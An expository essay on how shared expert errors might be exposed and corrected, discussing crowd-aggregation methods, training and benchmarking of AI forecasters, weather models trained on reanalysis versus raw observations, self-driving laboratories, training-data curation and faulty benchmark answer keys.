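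Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. In a test on art prices, a typical art professional shown a work worth $100,000 had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared fact once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price once about 25% of the professionals voted for it.

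Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't go beyond the evidence people have. If nobody in the crowd had heard of Harrisburg, there would be no minority to find. Similarly, asking biologists in 1940 to predict their colleagues' answers would probably not have corrected the chromosome count, but asking what they had seen on their own slides might have.

### Learning from prices or from results

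AI forecasters are mostly language models that read recent news about a question and then give a probability. Developers can train them to match the price on a prediction market, or they can train them on *resolved* questions, whose results are known. If q is the probability that the available evidence supports, a model that answers p has an expected Brier score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is luck, which the model can't control. Training on results therefore rewards the model for answering q, even if everyone else believes something different, while training on prices rewards it for answering the market price.

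But outcomes are a noisy training signal. Suppose a market prices a group of similar events at 75%, and they actually happen 70% of the time. A model trained on prices will learn 75%, however many examples it sees. The share of n such events that happen has a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n) around the true 70%, which falls below the market's 5-point error only after about 84 events. With fewer events, market prices are the better training data. Xu et al. (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe this choice as trading variance for bias. They also warn that a reward based on a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise that outcome, for instance by giving confident reasons for what was really a coin toss.

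Experiments haven't yet settled whether forecasting models learn better from market prices or from final results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from the prices of busy markets, and attributes the weak performance of some earlier systems to luck in the results. Training on prices is a good way to make a model about as accurate as the market, but it doesn't reward the model for disagreeing when the market is wrong.

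Training on outcomes has also worked. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model wrote several reasoned forecasts for each of many past questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers ranked the forecasts by how close they came to the outcome and trained the model to prefer the closer ones. They also trained control models on shuffled outcomes to check whether any improvement came from learning from outcomes or merely from reading more material.

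*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, each with news articles from before the forecast. The best system combined seven training runs and had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than much larger models. In simulated bets on Polymarket, it made a total profit of only $52, a 10% return, with a 20% return on questions where the market was unsure.

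Those models read articles that the researchers had collected for them. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a small model search for itself while training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Its calibration, or how closely its probabilities matched how often events happened, improved by 30–40%, while its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The 0.002 lead could easily be luck, so the saving is the more convincing result.

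Developers can produce more training questions by having language models write them from news reports. *AlphaBet* (2026) used 52,183 such questions for a comparison model, with outcomes from August 2025 to February 2026. Having more questions reduces the effect of luck, but only for events that newspapers report often.

### When the answer leaks

A model can only practise on a past event if it doesn't already know what happened. Xu et al. point out that pretraining text may include resolved questions. Web searches can also reveal the outcome, since a page with an old date may include a later update. Afifi and colleagues used several layers of filters to keep out anything published after each question's cutoff.

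Leaks are especially misleading when testing whether a model can correct shared errors, because they can look just like that ability. Suppose the crowd gave an event a 10% chance and it happened. A model that reasoned well from the same evidence would also assign it about 10%, but one exposed to a hint of the result might assign 60% and seem to have corrected the crowd's mistake. The leak would improve the model's score most when the crowd was most wrong.

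Several papers have concluded that language models beat superforecasters, based on past questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of analyses from the forecasting website Metaculus, treats these results as inconclusive, partly because many of the papers report that answers leaked to the models. Live questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

### Level with the best humans

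Metaculus runs the most direct live comparison. In spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 questions that AI systems, or bots, also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

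100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

so zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual result 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the four best individuals were still human, although nine of the top ten had been human in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the forecasts much worse.

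Results are similar on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, that superforecasters were still ahead. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they extended the trend in a straight line and projected a tie around late 2026. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms.

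The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it estimated how those forecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score still rests on forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment represents superforecasters and has a stake in the result, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

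The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly, doesn't have this weakness. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer competition and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

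### Does the AI add anything to the crowd?

An AI that is as accurate as the best forecasters may still make the same mistakes as they do. A less accurate AI can be useful if its mistakes are different enough, because a weighted average of its forecast and the crowd's will then beat the crowd alone. Suppose the crowd is typically off by 10 percentage points and the AI by 12.5, and neither is too high or too low on average. Including the AI improves the best weighted average only if the correlation between their errors is below 10/12.5, or 0.8. The combined forecast is typically off by 7.8 points if the errors are uncorrelated, and by 9.4 if their correlation is 0.5.

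Recent tests suggest that most AI forecasters add little to a market price. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price on market questions, so they can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The copier line* that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters did worse than the price they received. None reliably did better once the calculation allowed for luck among so many forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

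*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the same benchmark. Leading models consistently added close to zero information to the price, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times the paper's threshold, but only one round of human forecasts was available.

The 2026 football World Cup provided a live test with no risk of leaked results. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models research and forecast all 104 matches. All four models picked the same favourite in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Their returns on virtual bets ranged from −18% to +10%, but all four lost money when they bet against the market.

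These results concern markets that are usually accurate, so there may have been few shared errors to find. The more encouraging results come mainly from questions where the crowd was unsure. The model that Afifi and colleagues trained had its widest lead on such questions, and the simulated bets on Polymarket also paid best there. Improving on an undecided crowd is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can be right when the crowd is confidently wrong.

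### What forecasters got wrong about AI

The crowd was confident and mistaken in its forecasts of AI progress. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament about threats to humanity that included questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

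| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad result alone would not prove much, since unlikely things do happen. The four surprises are also not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. But both groups' forecasts were too low on every question, and extremizing would have made them worse. Squaring the odds would have lowered the specialists' forecast for the Olympiad from 8.6% to 0.9%.

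Later forecasts also often underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

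In August 2025, after the Olympiad result, Todd joined a panel of forecasters and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower. The best AI score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that many forecasters had revised their views in the right direction but not far enough, so their forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

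AI forecasters have made the same mistake. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. We would expect this if the AI systems had learned rules that work well on most other questions. Metaculus, for example, tells its bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This advice would have helped on the world events that Satopää and colleagues studied, because people expected too much change, but it makes the error larger on questions about AI progress.

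Telling forecasters to expect faster technological change would not be enough either, because participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists, for instance, expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. A model therefore has to learn from results in each area separately, or have some other basis for treating AI and hydrogen differently.

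The error wasn't universal, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and half of them expecting human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high on a programming test (88%, against 80.9%). Even this group underestimated the annualised revenue of leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. A crowd with different beliefs therefore avoided much of the error on benchmarks, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that it was the crowd to trust.

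### Questions that take years to answer

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, but the institute could grade only 38 of them in its first report, and the next group will not resolve until 2030. This delay makes it very hard to learn from results. In the earlier example, a model needed about 84 similar events to improve on a market that was off by 5 points. At one such event a year, collecting them would take about 84 years.

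The tournament gives little support for using accuracy on questions that resolve soon to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. Participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks such as human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also treats it as an open question whether AI systems that match superforecasters on well-defined questions would match them on vaguer, long-range ones.

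Some questions never resolve completely. If a government adopts a policy, nobody will observe what would have happened without it, so no result can show that the experts were wrong about the policy's effect. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute now studies such questions with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again as often as they like, so they can see the outcome of each choice.

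## Which data would expose and correct a shared error?

Researchers can replay a saved game as often as they like, but most measurements cost time and money. Before collecting data, it therefore helps to ask whether the result could show that the experts are wrong. That depends on a ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the consensus is wrong) / P(result if the consensus is right)

A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds that the appraisers' table is faulty. Another estimate from the table has a ratio of 1, because it would be about the same whether the table was faulty or sound.

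Some outcomes have a ratio close to 1 as well. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, as both the acid theory and the bacterial theory would predict, so healing was little evidence for one over the other. The theories differed on whether ulcers would return once a patient no longer had the bacteria, so the data worth collecting was how often they returned in those patients.

### How many oxen to weigh

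Suppose the appraisers' consensus is 10 kilograms too high on average, and its error varies from ox to ox with a standard deviation of 20 kilograms. If the errors follow a bell curve, finding one ox 10 kilograms lighter than the consensus is only 1.13 times as likely with a 10-kilogram bias as with no bias. But if 32 oxen are 10 kilograms lighter on average, the ratios for the individual oxen multiply to about 55. A person who had given the bias a 5% chance should now give it about 74%.

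The usual formula for planning a study leads to the same number of oxen:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / bias)² = 7.84 × (20/10)² ≈ 32

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists. Halving the bias quadruples the number of weighings needed. Detecting a bias of 5 kilograms requires weighing about 126 oxen, and detecting a bias of 1 kilogram requires weighing over 3,000. Further appraisals would not detect any of these biases, however many were collected.

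The calculation assumes that the scale is accurate and that the 32 oxen are typical of the rest. Both conditions often fail in practice.

### Matching the data to the cause

The most useful data depend on why the experts agree.

| Why the experts share the error | Data that could correct it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They all lack a fact | New measurements | Growing the stomach bacterium and treating patients for it |
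| They use the same faulty instrument | A second instrument with different faults | Patients' reports of knee pain, alongside X-ray grades |
| They defer to one another | Judgments recorded before discussion | Chromosome counts by people who don't know the textbook number |
| They are wrong about what causes what | Randomized trials or natural experiments | The trial of dexamethasone for Covid-19 |
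| They search in the wrong places | A checker that accepts any valid answer | The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture |

A second instrument helps only if its bias differs from that of the first. If one instrument reads T + b₁ and the other T + b₂, their readings differ by b₁ − b₂, which is zero when both have the same bias. An appraiser who checks the faulty table against a reprint of it will find perfect agreement. A scale that reads 3 kilograms too low will differ from the table by 13 kilograms, which shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which has the larger error. To find out, someone has to test both on an object of known weight.

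Recording judgments before discussion keeps experts from copying each other, but they may already have learned the expected answer. Hsu worked from his own slides in 1952 and still reported 48 chromosomes. Counts from people who don't know the expected number would be better evidence. A laboratory should also keep counts that look wrong rather than abandon the study as the Swedish team did.

A wrong belief about causes can persist however many outcomes are recorded, because experts' actions affect those outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a social worker's visit may itself make a child safer. If the visit works, the records may make it look as though the family never needed one. Experts can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a treatment that does nothing. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients recover from an illness without treatment, and doctors give all of them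 a useless drug. The doctors see 80% of their patients recover, which is also what they would see if the drug had cured people who needed it. If they withhold the drug from a random half, about 80% recover in both groups, which shows that the drug doesn't help.

When experts have searched in the wrong places, a checker can still reward an AI for a valid answer that they consider unlikely. The AI can therefore try approaches that a human reviewer would have rejected at the start, although the checker doesn't indicate which ones to try.

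### Many opinions and a few measurements

Expert opinions are cheap compared with measured outcomes, and they are still useful when they are biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine the two. They had machine-learning predictions in mind, but the arithmetic also works for experts' guesses. To estimate an average, one takes the average guess over many unmeasured cases and subtracts the average error of the guesses on a few measured ones:

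estimate = average guess (N unmeasured cases) − average of (guess − outcome) (n measured cases)

The range that should contain the true average 95% of the time is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N)

where s is the spread of the errors and v is the spread of the guesses.

Suppose a buyer wants to know the average weight of a very large herd. The appraisers have estimated the weights of 10,000 oxen, and their average estimate is 510 kilograms. The buyer weighs another 100 oxen, chosen at random. The appraisers' estimates for these oxen are 10 kilograms too high on average, and the errors have a spread of 20 kilograms. The true weights have a spread of 60 kilograms. For simplicity, assume that the sample averages exactly match those of the whole herd.

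| Method | Estimated average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the 10,000 estimates | 510 kg | ± 1.2 kg |
| Use only the 100 weighings | 500 kg | ± 11.8 kg |
| Combine them | 500 kg | ± 4.1 kg |

Trusting the estimates gives the narrowest range, but that range excludes the true average. The combined method needs 100 weighings for a precision that would otherwise take about 820. The buyer uses the scale only to measure the appraisers' bias, which takes fewer weighings because the appraisers are good at telling large oxen from small ones, so their errors vary much less than the weights do.

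According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers who skip the correction may also collect too few cases, because treating predictions as if they were measurements makes a study look more powerful than it is.

Including very poor guesses can make the result less precise. Appraisers who named weights at random, with a spread of 60, would widen the buyer's range to ± 16.7 kilograms. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying every guess by a number λ, chosen from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the guesses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the guesses are biased.

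The method corrects the average error, which may not help with individual cases. The appraiser's estimates, for example, were 30 kilograms too high for one dealer's oxen and 10 too low for the rival's. Subtracting the average error of 10 kilograms would leave his estimates 20 too high for the first dealer and 20 too low for the rival. Correcting both errors requires either weighings of each dealer's oxen or a model that learns to predict his error from what is known about each ox.

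The measured cases must also be representative. Suppose the table is right for a small breed and 20 kilograms too high for a large one, and the herd is half of each. If the buyer weighs only large oxen, the correction will be 20 kilograms instead of 10, and the estimate will be 490. The range around it will still be narrow, so the buyer will be confident in an estimate that is now too low. Hospital records often have this flaw, because doctors choose whom to test. A hospital could reduce the problem by giving a cheap, safe test to a random sample of the patients doctors would otherwise send home. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some cases where the measured cases differ from the rest, but only if researchers know enough about the difference to adjust for it.

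### Learning the weather from a reconstruction

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between learning from processed data and learning from raw measurements. Most AI weather models learned from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with short forecasts from a physics model. The most widely used one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It covers the whole world from 1950 onward, including places that have never had a weather station. That coverage makes it excellent training material, but training on it also rewards a model for reproducing its errors.

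Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, found one of these errors by accident. They were studying mistakes in six-hour forecasts by GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on ERA5. On about 7% of mornings, GraphCast's temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were far below ERA5's, sometimes by 5°C. But the jump was in ERA5's temperatures, and nothing was unusual in its clouds, rainfall or temperatures higher in the atmosphere.

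The cause was a cluster of Ethiopian weather stations that often skip their 9 a.m. report and send one at noon. ERA5's software accepts reports up to three hours early or late, so it compared the noon temperature with a forecast for 9 a.m. It discards readings that differ from the forecast by more than 7.5°C, which usually excluded the noon reading, but on days when the morning warmed up less, the reading passed. Because there were few other stations nearby, the reading then raised ERA5's temperature over an area about 1,000 kilometres wide. When the stations had reported at both 6 a.m. and noon, the software used the noon report, so the error was always too warm.

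GraphCast had learned from decades of such data, yet on ordinary mornings its forecasts for the region were only 0.14°C too warm. Christensen and colleagues suggest that it may have partly detected that the false temperatures did not fit the rest of the atmosphere. But a model that could not predict when the false readings would occur would also have a similarly small bias. The false readings were typically about 3°C too warm, so such a model would minimise its squared error by forecasting about 7% of 3°C, or 0.2°C, too warm every morning.

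Comparing GraphCast with its training data could expose the error in that data because the error was intermittent. GraphCast would have copied a constant error, so the comparison would not have revealed it.

The data used to grade a model matters as much as the data used to train it. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026), three forecasting models had much smaller wind errors when graded against ERA5 than against local weather stations. Part of the difference is expected, because a station measures the wind at one spot and ERA5 estimates an average over a large area. But someone who saw only the ERA5 comparison would expect the forecasts to be much more accurate than local people would find them.

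### Learning the weather from instruments

Several teams have now trained forecasting models without a reanalysis. *GraphDOP* (2024), from ECMWF, introduced a model whose inputs and outputs are all observations, such as satellite readings and station temperatures. In mid-2025 the model's forecasts for the upper atmosphere were still one to two days behind those of ECMWF's physics model, so its five-day forecast was about as accurate as the physics model's six- or seven-day forecast (ECMWF, 2025).

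The following winter, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues reported better results in *AI-DOP*. They tested both models on June 2022, at the same resolution and against direct measurements. GraphDOP's error for near-ground air temperature started at 1.8°C, against 2.4°C for the physics model, and stayed smaller until the fourth day. Its error for near-ground winds was smaller for all ten days. In the upper atmosphere outside the tropics, the two models were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the physics model did better. GraphDOP's errors are larger in winter, partly because its training data include few observations of conditions such as snow. By November 2026, a newer version was making daily forecasts from live observations, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

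Another system, ObsCast, forecasts local weather up to 18 hours ahead. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained it only on observations from satellites, radar, weather balloons and ground stations, and set aside about 800 American and 280 European stations for testing. ObsCast beat the leading physics models in most comparisons, even at the stations left out of training. It also avoided the main American short-range model's known tendency to overestimate wind speeds.

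Using raw observations removed some inherited errors from ObsCast, but left information gaps that a physics model fills by calculation. At longer range, ObsCast did badly along the northern border of the United States because it lacked a continuous forecast of the weather arriving from Canada. Its lead in forecasting rain faded after four to eight hours. The researchers suggest that rain depends heavily on conditions higher in the atmosphere, which its observations cover only partly.

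Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, trained a global model on both ERA5 and direct measurements, so that ERA5 filled gaps in the measurements and the measurements corrected ERA5 where they could. The model had a much smaller bias in surface temperature than the leading physics models. It also outperformed ECMWF's best physics model on 91% of the metrics, though this figure deserves caution because they scored each system's forecasts against that system's own reconstruction of the weather. When they scored both against ERA5, the figure was 85%, but this comparison may favor FuXiWeather2 because it was trained on ERA5.

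The most convincing test of FuXiWeather2 used satellite measurements that none of the systems had received. Its estimates for the lower atmosphere matched these measurements better than ERA5's did. But near the ground, all the systems differed from the measurements in the same direction. Either the systems share an error or the measurements have one, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

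Google DeepMind has also added direct measurements to its training data. *WeatherNext 3* describes a model that learns from station readings and satellite rainfall estimates as well as reconstructed weather. The paper reports that the model had much smaller errors than other global models at stations not used in its training.

We shouldn't treat raw measurements as the truth, however, because stations have faults too. Testing a model on new stations does not reveal a fault that all stations share. Rainfall has no agreed standard, according to *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations to Generate Accurate Precipitation* (2026). A model trained on satellite estimates of rain matched those estimates at least as well as ERA5 did, perhaps partly because it learned the satellites' errors.

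### Letting the system choose its experiments

An AI system that controls a laboratory can go and get the data it needs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle of such a self-driving laboratory. The system represents what it currently knows, chooses an experiment and runs it with automated equipment, and the result then informs its next choice. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice as a formula. The system picks the experiment with the highest value of

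expected benefit + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

where η, λ and κ determine how much each term counts. The expected information is the amount, in bits, by which the result should reduce the system's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a positive result if the consensus is right and a 90% chance if a rival theory is right. A system that gives the consensus a 90% chance of being right expects to gain 0.21 bits of information from running it. A system that gives the consensus a 99.9% chance expects 0.0025 bits, over 80 times less, so it will almost always have a better use for its equipment. Even if it ran the experiment and got a positive result, it would still be about 99% sure of the consensus, while the less certain system would drop from 90% to 50%.

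A system that has absorbed the experts' confidence will therefore rarely test what they are confident about. Its developers could raise η or reserve some experiments for beliefs that nobody has tested recently. The system's list must also include the rival theory, because updating the odds can't add a hypothesis that nobody has proposed.

In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by running code, and searches for the results that most change its own beliefs. Since the model learned many of those beliefs from people, a result that changes them may surprise experts too. Experts did find about two-thirds of the system's discoveries surprising. The system is also instructed to count an experiment as successful if its result is clear, whether or not it supports the hypothesis. But surprising results can also arise by chance. If a system tests 1,000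 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look like discoveries, and a search for surprises will tend to select them. Each surprising result therefore needs to be tested on new data.

AutoDiscovery works on existing data. Physical laboratories can test expectations more directly, as Andrew Cooper's team at the University of Liverpool showed in 2020. The chemists chose a set of additives that might help a catalyst make hydrogen from water, and a mobile robot ran 688 experiments with different mixtures in eight days. It kept the additives that helped and dropped others that proved harmful, and its best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with. The results corrected some of the chemists' guesses, though the chemists had offered them only as possibilities to test.

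Most self-driving laboratories try to optimise a product or learn which conditions lead to which results, so their successes are better evidence of speed than of an ability to correct experts. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one that took two hours to test 30 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into other chemicals. The scientists could inspect the relationships its model had learned and edit them by hand to fit their chemical intuition. This is sensible when data are scarce and the intuition is sound, but it can also put a shared error back into a model that the experiments might have corrected. A simple safeguard would be to keep the unedited model as well and see which version better predicts the results for the next 30 catalysts.

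Automated laboratories can also have faulty instruments. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new inorganic materials. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists argued the next year that none of them were new, and that the error arose largely because A-Lab's software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify materials. Running more experiments with the same software would have produced more false discoveries.

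The remedy for a faulty instrument is to use a different one, but most self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a scientific goal, then designs its own laboratory layout, programs the robots and plans the workflow. The researchers tested it by making quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals. This tested only whether the system works, but a laboratory that can rebuild itself could eventually check a suspicious result by a second method.

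### What to keep in a collection of texts

Language models learn mainly from text, and the people who select that text determine which errors a model could discover. A collection that contained only textbooks from 1950 would state that humans have 48 chromosomes, without expressing any doubt. If the collection also included the published photographs of chromosomes, a capable model could check the number by counting them.

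Raw data are therefore worth keeping even when a good summary exists. In the Ethiopian case, the stations recorded the correct temperatures but software assigned them to the wrong hour, so anyone with the original reports can undo the error. Weather researchers have begun to publish such data in a form that models can use. Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (November 2026), for example, announced open collections of rainfall and satellite data covering several decades.

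Null results, in which a study finds no effect, matter for a similar reason. If 20 laboratories test a useless drug, about one of them will find a statistically significant effect by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, a model can't distinguish its result from evidence of a drug that works, but the difference is obvious from all 20 results.

Dissent is also worth keeping in the training data, mainly for the reasons and measurements that dissenters give. Developers often filter training text for quality, and a filter that removed whatever contradicted the textbooks in 1955 would have removed the correct chromosome number. A safer filter would judge how well a document supports its claims instead of whether its conclusion is popular. Kucharski suggests that when people label data, a model can learn the whole distribution of their answers instead of a single consensus label. This at least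 preserves the minority's answer, which a later measurement may show to be right.

Recording where a claim came from also helps. Forty textbooks that repeat Painter's number all rely on the same count, but a model trained without this information may treat them as 40 pieces of evidence.

Without dates, a collection that covers the 1930s to the 1960s would seem to show biologists divided over whether humans have 46 or 48 chromosomes, perhaps with most favouring 48. With dates, a model could learn that they changed their minds soon after a better method appeared. Dates can also show whether an expert formed a judgment before or after hearing what others thought, and they let researchers build the historical models that test whether an AI could have found an error in time.

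### When no outcome arrives

Some outcomes arrive too late to help. If experts are wrong about how a material will behave after a century underground, nobody can wait to find out before deciding whether to bury waste in it. Researchers can look for earlier evidence, such as how a sample corrodes in an accelerated test. But the link between the test and the century underground is also an expert belief, and it may be wrong. Tests that rely on different assumptions give some protection because they are less likely to share the same error. For example, a piece of similar material from an ancient shipwreck has aged at the natural rate.

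Other questions have no outcome to check answers against. Kucharski contrasts the weight of an ox, which anyone can check, with the emotion in a short comment, about which two readers may disagree without either being wrong. Developers can choose whose judgment a model should learn, or train it to predict how people's judgments vary. Either way, the model's accuracy measures only how well it predicts people's judgments, not whether those judgments are correct.

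Disputed values are harder still, because people disagree about what would count as evidence. If most experts in medical ethics give too little weight to some kind of suffering, there is no measurement that everyone would accept as evidence of the error. An AI might still find that the experts apply a principle to one group of patients and ignore it for another. Pointing out this inference gap could change some minds. But the experts could restore consistency by changing either judgment, and consistent values can still be wrong, if values can be wrong at all.

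However, beliefs about values often rest on beliefs about facts, which data can correct. Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because they thought babies hardly felt pain and partly for fear that anaesthetics would harm them. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a randomized trial in premature babies. Those who received the painkiller fentanyl during surgery had much smaller stress reactions and fewer complications afterwards. The trial gave doctors strong reasons to change their practice, but if fentanyl had made surgery slightly more dangerous, the trial could not have shown how much extra risk they should accept to spare a baby pain.

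## How could anyone tell that the AI is right and the experts are wrong?

The fentanyl trial could change doctors' minds because its measurements did not depend on what anyone believed about babies' pain. An AI that contradicts the experts often has no such measurement to support it, at least at first. Researchers usually grade AI systems against an answer key, and experts usually write the key.

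### When the answer key is wrong

Several well-known AI tests have penalised correct answers, as an answer key made from the appraisers' estimates would.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search the scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of those systems and a group of independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the rest depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, although researchers had made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect it to be a solid rather than a gas.

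According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The selection rule then raised the share of faulty questions, because a question entered the exam only if leading models' answers differed from the official one. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and a model can answer 80% of all questions correctly. The rule keeps the 190 sound questions that the model gets wrong and practically all of the 50 faulty ones, since the model's answer rarely matches a wrong official answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

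FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. The exam's developers ran their own check and estimated the error rate at about 18%. But both checks rely on what specialists know or have published, so they can catch one question writer's mistake but would pass an answer that repeats an error shared by the whole field.

Physics tests have similar faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 250 questions from four tests on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They found that 143 questions had a faulty official answer or faulty wording, and that on 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. The other 12 were the model's own mistakes. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same value.

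After the corrections, the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the second figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that remained. The audit could only raise the score, because the physicists examined questions that the model had apparently failed. If the model and the answer key made the same mistake, the answer counted as correct and nobody checked it. A search for shared errors would need to audit a sample of the "correct" answers too.

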